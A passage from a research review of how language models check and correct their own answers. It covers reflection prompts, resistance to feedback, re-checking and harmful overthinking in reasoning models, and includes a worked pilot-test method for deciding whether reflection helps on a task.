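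Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the errors a model makes naturally. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Tsui treats these rates as a minimum estimate of how many of the errors the models had the knowledge to catch, though a few of the successes may have been lucky second attempts.

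Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, estimate more directly how often models fail to fix an error because they don't notice it. They planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult requests, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Then they asked two models to improve the answers, with and without feedback about the error.

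| | Errors fixed without feedback | Errors fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

Feedback removed about two thirds of Gemini's failures and three fifths of Qwen's. These figures probably overstate how many failures came from not noticing the error, because one form of feedback also explained how to fix it. All the answers contained an error, so the test does not show how often the models would have made a correct answer worse.

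Models also tend to have trouble noticing the errors that they have trouble fixing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini to choose between two of Qwen's revisions, only one of which had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed without feedback, but 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with feedback.

### Repeating the same kind of mistake

If a critique identifies what went wrong, the next attempt should at least avoid that fault. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested this on an open-ended writing task in *Illusions of reflection*. Eight models had to supply trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. They were not allowed to copy questions from published tests of this kind. In half of the sessions, the models invented their own questions, and in the other half they looked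 for suitable existing riddles.

Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any judge found a violation. The models that wrote the questions then explained their failures, wrote advice to themselves and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. This was not intrinsic reflection, because the models had been told which questions failed.

As with an answer key, the models replaced only the failures, so much of that gain could have come from having a second chance. If each replacement had the same chance of success as a first attempt, a simple calculation gives these results:

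| | First attempt | Expected after an equally good retry | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing questions | 17.2% | 31.4% | 28.1% |
| Finding existing riddles | 28.9% | 49.4% | 60.2% |

Reflection did no better than this simple estimate when the models had to invent questions. It did better when they searched for existing riddles, perhaps because they learned what to avoid from the rejected ones. The estimate is rough because success varied between sessions. A plain instruction to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, explanations, did somewhat better on average, but the difference was not significant in six of the eight models.

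When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85.4% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that this would happen 74.7% of the time by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common, so the excess was about 11 points. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, reasoning that it was not part of the published tests. The riddle was in those tests, and on the next attempt the model chose it again with the same justification. The model could state the rule against copying, but it wrongly believed that the riddle complied.

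The judges were imperfect, and their agreement with human reviewers was only moderate. Some of the repeated failures may therefore be repeated misjudgements.

### Resistance to good feedback

Models sometimes fail to correct an answer even with detailed help. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at questions from nine tasks, including competition mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback. The researchers gave it the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but masked the final answer if the feedback revealed it.

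Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. After ten attempts, the best models were still below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback. They fell short by 15 to 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 3 to 8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the errors that remained for two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four of the tasks. Depending on the task and version, o4-mini classified 62.8% to 100% of these errors as failures to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the others came from poor feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the classifications in a sample. The 100% figures are weaker evidence because they come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and few can have remained unsolved.

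On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options even after being told each time that those options were wrong. With four options, ruling out each rejected answer would lead to the right one by the fourth attempt. Sampling 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed improved accuracy, but it still fell short of the target. Resistance to feedback did not clearly depend on how confident the model was, how familiar the subject was or how many steps the problem needed.

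A model can correct its answer after feedback without having used the feedback. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) collected 6,630 cases in which OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o3, went from a wrong answer to a right one over repeated rounds of feedback. GPT-5 classified 47.7% of these changes as driven by the feedback. GPT-5 was also one of the models studied, so the exact share is uncertain.

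Feedback from a language model can be vague or mistaken. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a program to check texts against precise rules, such as an exact word count or a list of required words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions. Average success over three kinds of rule ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Language models are therefore not inherently resistant to feedback, though these tasks require much less knowledge and reasoning than competition mathematics.

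The experiment also separated skill at revising from skill at writing a first draft. When several small models revised the same drafts to reach an exact word count, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% to 85% of the time and the others 8% to 34%. Llama did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

Between 79% and 90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. To test whether the conversation history caused this repetition, the researchers deleted it from selected runs of two small models, leaving only the task, the current draft and its feedback. The models became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft on the next attempt, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%.

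## Re-checking inside reasoning models

In most of the experiments so far, the model was prompted to review a finished answer. Reasoning models do much of their checking unprompted, before they answer. For example, they may repeat a calculation or try a different approach.

### How checking moved into the reasoning

Developers strengthen re-checking mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer. An attempt that makes a mistake and corrects it earns the same reward as one that was right throughout, so training can reinforce the correction. Developers also train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones.

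*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reflect only sporadically before reinforcement learning and much more often afterwards. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from reasoning models and 3–15% of those from comparison models.

Results for reflection prompts may not apply to this kind of checking, because a reflection prompt can hint that the answer is wrong and a check during reasoning doesn't. The model can also keep reasoning after it wrongly doubts itself, whereas the usual reflection procedure goes straight from the critique to the revised answer.

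Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested how a mistaken doubt affects a small DeepSeek reasoning model. At 90 points in its reasoning where the model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. When they made the model answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended on the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

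A model that checks its work while reasoning may still abandon a correct answer when challenged afterward. For example, the reasoning model o1-preview became less accurate on BoolQ after being asked "Are you sure?"

### How often re-checking changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much re-checking adds to accuracy. On five mathematics benchmarks, they collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked each line where a solution reached a possible final answer (a "candidate answer"). Human reviewers checked a sample of these marks and judged 94% correct. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

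Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These gains are small, but all eight models gained, whereas many reflection prompts lowered accuracy. Checks can be useful even if they rarely change an answer, since a check on a right answer should confirm it. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, the model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer therefore corrected, on balance, about a fifth of the answers that would have been wrong. Kang and colleagues also trained a model to predict which problems needed more reflection. With its help, the accuracy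 loss shrank from 3.8 points to 2.9, and the token saving was still 24.5%.

Kang and colleagues did not count checks that a model makes before it reaches any candidate answer. Long and colleagues included these by having GPT-5 classify every step in solutions from four models. Reflections often made up about a third or more of the steps. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 40–58% of the reflections rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others changed the approach. About 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the result.

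Both studies found that models reflected more on the easier problems of MATH-500 than on the harder ones of AIME, where they had more errors to fix.

### Why training on reflections improves first answers

Reflections correct few answers, yet training on text with many reflections makes models more accurate. To find out why, Kang and colleagues cut off reasoning models' correct solutions after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each version. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the version with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the one with the least.

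Models trained on solutions cut at the sixth candidate answer scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3, even though the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, but the gain from reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

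Kang and colleagues suggest that training on solutions with more reflection helps a model solve new problems because these solutions show it several ways of solving the same problem. They did not test this directly, but another of their experiments makes it less likely that the benefit comes from seeing mistakes corrected. When they varied the share of training solutions containing a corrected mistake from 0% to 100%, accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no clear trend, and the chance that a right candidate answer followed a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%.

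This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that training on text with corrections greatly reduced a model's failure to correct its own errors. But all the training sets in this experiment contained re-checking and differed only in whether the re-checking found a mistake. A model may learn the habit of checking equally well from either kind of example.

### Harmful overthinking

A model can also reach the right answer during its reasoning and then end on a wrong one, which is harmful overthinking. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to say which animal would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. The model first answered krill, which was correct, but then changed its answer to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase.

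To find such cases, Caldarella and colleagues split each chain of reasoning into steps at its line breaks. They kept only the first i steps, added a sentence in which the model appears to have found the solution, and made it state an answer. They repeated this for every i from 0, with no reasoning, to N, the full chain. If zᵢ is 1 when the answer after i steps is right and 0 when it is wrong, then the model has overthought harmfully when

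zᵢ = 1 for some i < N, but z_N = 0

If the final answer is still right, the extra steps are merely wasted, which Caldarella and colleagues call verbose overthinking.

Their main tests used five models that answer questions about images. Among questions that a model had answered correctly at some point, the rate of harmful overthinking was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for free-form ones. They also tested two models on text alone. These models reached the right answer but then ended on a wrong one for 20–22% of GPQA's science questions and 33% of AIME 2025 problems. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised Qwen3's accuracy on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%.

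No one could use this stopping rule in practice, because it needs the answer key. It also gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options at each of ten cuts, the last of which gives its final answer. It would hit the right option at least once on 94% of questions. On 69% it would do so and then give a wrong final answer, which counts as harmful overthinking. Real answers from successive cuts are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, which gave it many chances to hit the right option by luck.

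Caldarella and colleagues reply that if the right answers had been lucky, harmful overthinking should have been at least as common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier, but it was less common. This is good evidence that random guessing does not explain all of the harmful overthinking, though the two formats also contained different questions, and the free-form ones may have been harder. A model can also alternate between two plausible numbers on a free-form problem, so its answer depends on where its reasoning is cut off. The rates therefore probably overstate how often models abandoned an answer they had properly worked out.

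Guan, Li and colleagues (*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, 2026) reduced the influence of luck by collecting 16 answers at each cut in the reasoning. Across six models, accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 9.03 points lower than at the best cut, and 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that cut. The drop was 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 17.0 on GPQA.

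Choosing the best of many cuts still favours lucky results. If a model had a 50% chance of being right at each of 32 cuts, and accuracy at each cut were estimated from 16 answers, the best cut would look about 75% accurate. Further reasoning would then appear to lower accuracy by 25 points, although it had done no harm. This effect is largest when a model is unsure of its answer, which may partly explain the large drop on GPQA.

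Zhou, Rong and Lin avoided this problem by generating new continuations. They checked the answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model every 512 tokens on MATH-500 and found 379 chains in which it had the right answer within the first 2,048 tokens. From the first check with the right answer in each chain, they let the model continue four times. On average, it lost the right answer in 3.6% of continuations (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 5.2%), which is a retention rate of about 96% in the terms used for reflection prompts. In 348 of the 379 chains, all four continuations kept the right answer.

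The losses were concentrated in a few problems. In a related test with eight new solutions to each of 367 problems, ten problems produced 40% of the cases in which the model reached a right answer early and then lost it. The overall rate of such cases was 3.4%, and only slightly higher (3.8%) on the harder problems of OlympiadBench. The models are small, but the design gives the best estimate so far of how much harm continued reasoning does.

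Harmful overthinking may also occur outside mathematics and science. *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026) tested whether models could find a concept that connects several clue words. Some, especially Qwen3-max and Kimi-k2, reached the right concept and then replaced it with a related but wrong one.

### Why stopping early is not a simple cure

Stopping a model's reasoning early can lower accuracy, even though continued reasoning can spoil a right answer. Caldarella and colleagues stopped a model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the average length of the reasoning by about half, but it lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3% and raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. A stable answer may be wrong, and stopping removes the chance to correct it.

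To find the most that early stopping could gain, Zhou, Rong and Lin used the answer key to stop each chain at its best checkpoint. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. It also saved 39% of the tokens, so for these models the main benefit of a good stopping rule would be using fewer tokens. None of the practical rules they tested improved accuracy while also reducing token use.

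### Easy problems, hard problems and longer reasoning

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, directly controlled how long models reasoned. If a model was about to stop before reaching a set number of tokens, they added "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the limit, they ended its reasoning and took its answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B at limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

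They found that continued reasoning became harmful sooner on easy problems. On the two easiest of the five levels of MATH-500, changes from right to wrong began to outnumber changes from wrong to right at about 2,000 tokens. On the hardest level, this happened at about 8,000 tokens. This fits the accuracy formula for reflection prompts, since the model has few errors to fix on easy problems.

On a counting problem, R1-32B had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. With 8,000 tokens, it wrote that it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198. Zhou, Ling and colleagues examined 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong and judged that 54 involved this kind of explicit reconsideration. In another 16, the model tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10, its text had become repetitive or unfocused.

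The exact thresholds are much less certain than the general pattern. The main experiment used only 60 AIME problems, and R1-32B's accuracy on them fell from 55.8% at 12,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000, a difference of about half a problem. These figures do not fit the paper's description of its method, because with one deterministic answer per problem at each limit, accuracy would move in steps of 1.7 points. The paper also gives two different p-values for the AIME crossover at 7,000 tokens, 0.038 in the text and 0.014 in a table.

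The counts of changed answers are also inconsistent. The paper describes each count as covering all changes from a given limit up to 16,000 tokens. Such a count cannot grow as the starting limit rises, yet the number of changes from right to wrong increases from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues also looked at solutions of natural length, to check that "Wait" had not caused the decline. R1-32B's accuracy was 71.9% when it stopped before 4,000 tokens and 44.7% when it wrote more than 12,000. But models tend to write more on harder problems, so this comparison does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

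Zhou, Rong and Lin explain how accuracy can fall with length even if no answer gets worse. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer. If two of the right ones finish, accuracy among the chains still running falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. They therefore split the change in accuracy into two parts:

change in accuracy = change in the answers of chains still running + effect of other chains finishing

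For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Answers in the chains that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but the average dropped by 24.4 points because the chains that finished and left the group were mostly correct. Answers in running chains also improved in the other five models tested. The evidence is weaker for longer reasoning. In a test with up to 16,384 tokens, the estimated improvement was 7.9 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 21.8.

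This objection does not apply to the forced-length experiment, because it tested every problem at every limit. But that experiment measures the effect of making a model continue past the point where it would have stopped, which may cause errors that ordinary re-checking does not.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned longer. Its reasoning sometimes reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

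They also sampled five answers to each question without setting a length and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a model may still have written more because that attempt had already gone wrong.

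The effect of longer reasoning varied with the task and how the researchers controlled its length. On logic puzzles with many clues, when the models chose their own length, most were less accurate in their longer answers. When the researchers set the length, the results for five of the nine models were too noisy to show a trend. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

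### More reasoning in current models

Recent models often benefit from more reasoning on long practical tasks. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tested them on data work in large organisations at each effort setting they offer:

| Average score | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
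| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 17.4 |

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) likewise found steep gains from higher effort for the Claude 5.5 models on tasks of scientific judgement, but not for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results show that the declines on specially built tasks are not a general rule, but it is unclear how much re-checking contributed to the gains, since higher effort also gives a model more room to plan and explore.

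Elsewhere the gains are smaller or less consistent. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models had to identify what a word meant in a given sentence. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased GPT-5 Nano's score from 77.0% to 84.3%, but GPT-5.5's only from 95.0% to 95.6%. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 92.2% to 91.8%.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested models on 113 programming tasks and counted a task as lost if a model had solved it at lower effort but failed all four attempts at higher effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when it moved from high to extra-high effort, while GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost 8 when it moved from high to maximum effort. The losses are weak evidence of overthinking, because a split of 7 to 12 could easily be chance and some tasks would switch between solved and failed in repeated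 runs at the same effort.

Where a model spends its effort may matter more than how much it spends in total. *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on visual puzzles solved through a series of actions, found that higher effort helped only some models. The stronger models concentrated their thinking on the hardest tasks without thinking more overall, while the weaker ones thought almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones.

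### Training models to re-check more selectively

To remove needless checks without losing useful ones, Long and colleagues built a collection of a model's past rechecks, each labeled by whether it had found an error. When the model begins a new recheck, their system looks up similar cases. If those rarely found an error, it inserts a short instruction to move on. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy, without changing the model's weights.

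Training can also improve these checks. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge their own solutions. The models then judged their solutions much more accurately and needed significantly fewer tokens to solve a problem.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DASH, which changes how reinforcement learning assigns credit. A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at a problem and gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame, depending on the final answer. If a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, GRPO penalises the good reasoning along with the bad. DASH divides each attempt at the points where the model states an answer. It rewards stretches that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong answer, with a smaller reward each time the model confirms the same right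 answer.

They trained a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters using GRPO, a variant called DR-GRPO that corrects a bias related to length, and a version of GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers:

| Accuracy (%) | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
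| GRPO with brevity bonus | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.9 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
| DR-GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

Adding DASH to DR-GRPO raised average accuracy by 1.3 points and barely changed the length of the responses. Statements that the model was abandoning an approach appeared 41% less often, while statements identifying contradictions in its own work appeared 13% more often. Rewarding shorter answers with the brevity bonus did not raise average accuracy above that of plain GRPO. DASH also improved on GRPO in two larger models, by 1.5 and 4.1 points.

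The evidence that DASH works by preventing harmful overthinking is mixed. Lee and colleagues report that right answers turned wrong most often on AIME 2025, so DASH should have helped most on that benchmark. Adding it to GRPO raised accuracy there by 1.8 points, but adding it to DR-GRPO lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

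## How to decide whether to use reflection on a new task

Only people who can change a model's weights can use training methods such as DASH. Everyone else has to decide whether to send a reflection prompt. You can't settle this for a new task from published results, because retention and recovery rates differ so much between models, prompts and kinds of question. A pilot test on your own questions is more informative.

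### A pilot test with 400 questions

Start with a few hundred questions like the ones the model will actually receive, and write down the correct answers. Collect and store the model's first answers, then run the exact reflection prompt you plan to use on them. The model must not see the correct answers, and the first prompt should already include any instructions about the task that appear in the reflection prompt. Then count the four outcomes. In this invented example, the model got 300 of 400 questions right at first:

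| | Right after reflection | Wrong after reflection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 276 | 24 | 300 |
| Wrong at first | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 288 | 112 | 400 |

After reflection, the model kept 276 of its 300 correct answers, a retention rate of 92%, and corrected 12 of its 100 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 12%. Losing 24 correct answers and gaining only 12 lowered accuracy from 75% to 72%.

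These rates give a break-even accuracy of 60%, well below the model's 75%. The rates may differ for easier or harder questions, which would need their own pilot.

### Could the loss be due to chance?

McNemar's test uses only the 36 questions where reflection turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. If reflection had no net effect, harmful and helpful changes would be equally likely, and you would expect about 18 of each. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

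χ² = (24 − 12)² / (24 + 12) = 144 / 36 = 4.0

A value of 4.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, so if reflection had no net effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4.6% of the time. That is just below the usual 5% cut-off, but the formula is an approximation. An exact calculation, which treats each change as a coin toss, gives about 0.065. The pilot is therefore fairly good evidence of harm, but not conclusive. It's still enough to decide against reflection, which requires extra calls and shows no sign of a benefit.

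A smaller pilot would give much weaker evidence. With 100 questions and the same rates, you would see six harmful changes and three helpful ones, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.51. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) used 150 questions per benchmark and calculated that this could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points.

A large test can give a much clearer result. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to review its closed-book answers to 7,227 trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, with a χ² of 202.3. These figures imply that reflection made roughly 310 helpful changes and 40 harmful ones.

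### Comparing reflection with a vote

Even if reflection raises accuracy in the pilot, it should also beat a vote among three independent answers, which takes the same number of calls. If that vote gets 310 of the 400 questions right, reflection has to beat 77.5% rather than the 75% accuracy without reflection.

Mirzaei compared each method with a vote that used as many generated tokens, testing Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. The vote did better in all 18 comparisons in which the model judged or rewrote its own work, significantly so in 10. Self-Refine took seven calls per question and used five or six times as many tokens as a single answer, yet its final accuracy was exactly the same as a single answer's in five of the six settings.

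*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that revises a solution until the model reproduces it word for word, then spends the remaining computation on a new solution. In the main tests, 49% of first revisions changed nothing. With equal computation, the method matched voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. The stopping rule is still useful. If the model runs at a temperature of 0 and sees only the question and its latest answer, an unchanged revision means that further rounds with the same prompt will change nothing either.

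### Reflecting only when the answers disagree

Reflection that lowers accuracy overall may still help on some of the questions. Li and colleagues propose a guide for choosing them, based on their HotpotQA results:

- If you can estimate response accuracy with a tool or known answers, reflect when it is low.
- If you can also judge difficulty, reflect on hard questions even when response accuracy is intermediate.
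- If you can't estimate response accuracy, sample several answers and reflect when they disagree, especially on hard questions.

The last rule matters most because people rarely know the answers to the questions they ask. It uses agreement as a substitute for accuracy, since a model that keeps giving the same answer is more likely to be right. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three small models that each gave four answers to each school mathematics problem. An answer that appeared once was right 9.7% of the time, one that appeared twice 51.1%, and one that appeared three times 77.8%.

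You can also use the pilot to test this rule. Suppose you sampled four answers to each of the 400 questions, and the answers disagreed on 120 of them. Reflection made 10 helpful changes and 5 harmful ones on those 120 questions, and 2 helpful changes and 19 harmful ones on the other 280. Reflecting only on the 120 would give 305 right answers, or 76.25%. But a split of 10 to 5 could easily be chance (p is about 0.30), so you would need to confirm the gain on new questions. You would also have to compare it with a vote among the four answers, which requires no further sampling.

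Li and colleagues' full procedure takes nine calls per question, four for initial answers and five for the critiques and the final answer. Under their guide, you would make the last five calls only when the first four answers disagree. If that happened on 30% of questions, the average would be 5.5 calls per question.

Li and colleagues did not test the guide on new questions, and later evidence shows that disagreement among a model's answers isn't enough to make self-checking worthwhile. Agrawal and colleagues had small models check their own answers only when the four samples disagreed. On three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points lower than with a majority vote, though the smallest difference was not statistically significant. The models could only choose among their existing answers, whereas ordinary reflection lets a model write a new one.

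The models' checks did harm because they were weaker evidence than the votes. An answer with three votes has odds of about 3.5 to 1 of being right, while an answer with one vote has odds of about 1 to 9. A check would have to approve right answers about 32 times as often as wrong ones to justify choosing the one-vote answer over the three-vote answer. On these problems, the models' checks approved right answers only 1.6 times as often as wrong ones.

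### When the model is consistently wrong

Agreement among a model's answers is a poor guide to whether reflection is needed when the model repeats the same mistake. On JEEBench, a set of difficult entrance-exam questions, Agrawal and colleagues found that 46.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A rule that uses reflection only when answers disagree would have skipped all of these errors.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. In larger Qwen and Llama models, other errors were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. A popular misconception could easily produce such errors, though Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause.

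The rule of skipping reflection when a model's first answers agree may miss questions on which reflection would help. In the HotpotQA experiment, reflection raised accuracy on hard questions even when all four first answers were wrong. If those four answers had been identical, the rule would have excluded reflection.

Asking a second model the same question can reveal some of these self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling from one model would miss. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

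### Asking the model how confident it is

Having the model rate its own answer would take less compute than sampling several answers. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, but the ratings didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They told the model that it had just answered a question and asked it to rate its understanding of the question and answer from −5 to 5. They used 20 questions for which all ten sampled answers were right and 20 for which all ten were wrong. The ratings were typically 4 or 5 in both groups. The test was small, and the prompt asked about understanding, not directly about whether the answer was right.

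Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and became even more confident in their mistakes when they reasoned more. When shown their earlier reasoning in a new session and asked to find flaws in it, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 gave more accurate confidence ratings, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave less accurate ones.

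Newer results are more encouraging, especially when the system can compare a model's confidence with its past results. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the questions a model has answered, how confident it was, and whether it was right. For a new question, the system finds 50 similar past questions on which the model stated similar confidence, and calculates how often the model was right. It also shows the model some of this record, asks for a new confidence rating, and averages that rating with the past accuracy.

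The table shows how often each signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged over four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten samples | Past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.7% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 66.5% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
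| BBEH (hard reasoning) | 68.7% | 71.1% | 82.6% |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 84.5% | 89.1% | 90.4% |

Stated confidence is now far better than guessing and sometimes better than agreement, with a fraction of the computation. Using the model's past record worked best on all four benchmarks, though Zhang and colleagues found that agreement still worked better for short factual questions. On the reasoning benchmarks, a few hundred graded answers were enough to match ten-sample agreement wherever stated confidence was weak, so the labelled questions from a pilot could start a record. The grades must come from outside the model. An independent judge that agreed with the correct grades 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit, but when the model graded its own past answers, the method did worse than with no grades.

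### Why low confidence is not enough

These signals estimate whether an answer is wrong, but reflection helps only if the model can also fix it. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's stated confidence predicted well whether it would call its answer wrong. But when Gemma changed a wrong answer, neither its stated confidence nor the probability it had given to the words of its answer predicted whether the new one would be right. A detector trained on Gemma's internal activations did a little better, at 61% on the scale used in the table above. Using such a detector requires access to the model's activations, which most commercial services do not provide.

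*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that inserting a marker of high uncertainty into models' text made them reconsider much more often, but they still solved fewer than 40% of the mathematics problems in every condition.

A threshold for reflection should therefore depend on the recovery and retention rates as well as on confidence. If p is the chance that the first answer is wrong, reflection should help when p × recovery exceeds (1 − p) × (1 − retention). With the rates from the invented pilot, p must be above 8/(8 + 12), or 40%, which is equivalent to the break-even accuracy of 60%. The calculation assumes that the two rates are the same for doubtful and confident answers, which can be checked with the pilot data.

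*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) uses a similar rule for financial questions. Its system estimates how much of a draft answer is wrong and edits the draft only if the estimate exceeds a threshold set by measured recovery and damage rates. The system still inspects every draft, so the rule prevents unnecessary edits but doesn't reduce the computation used for checking.

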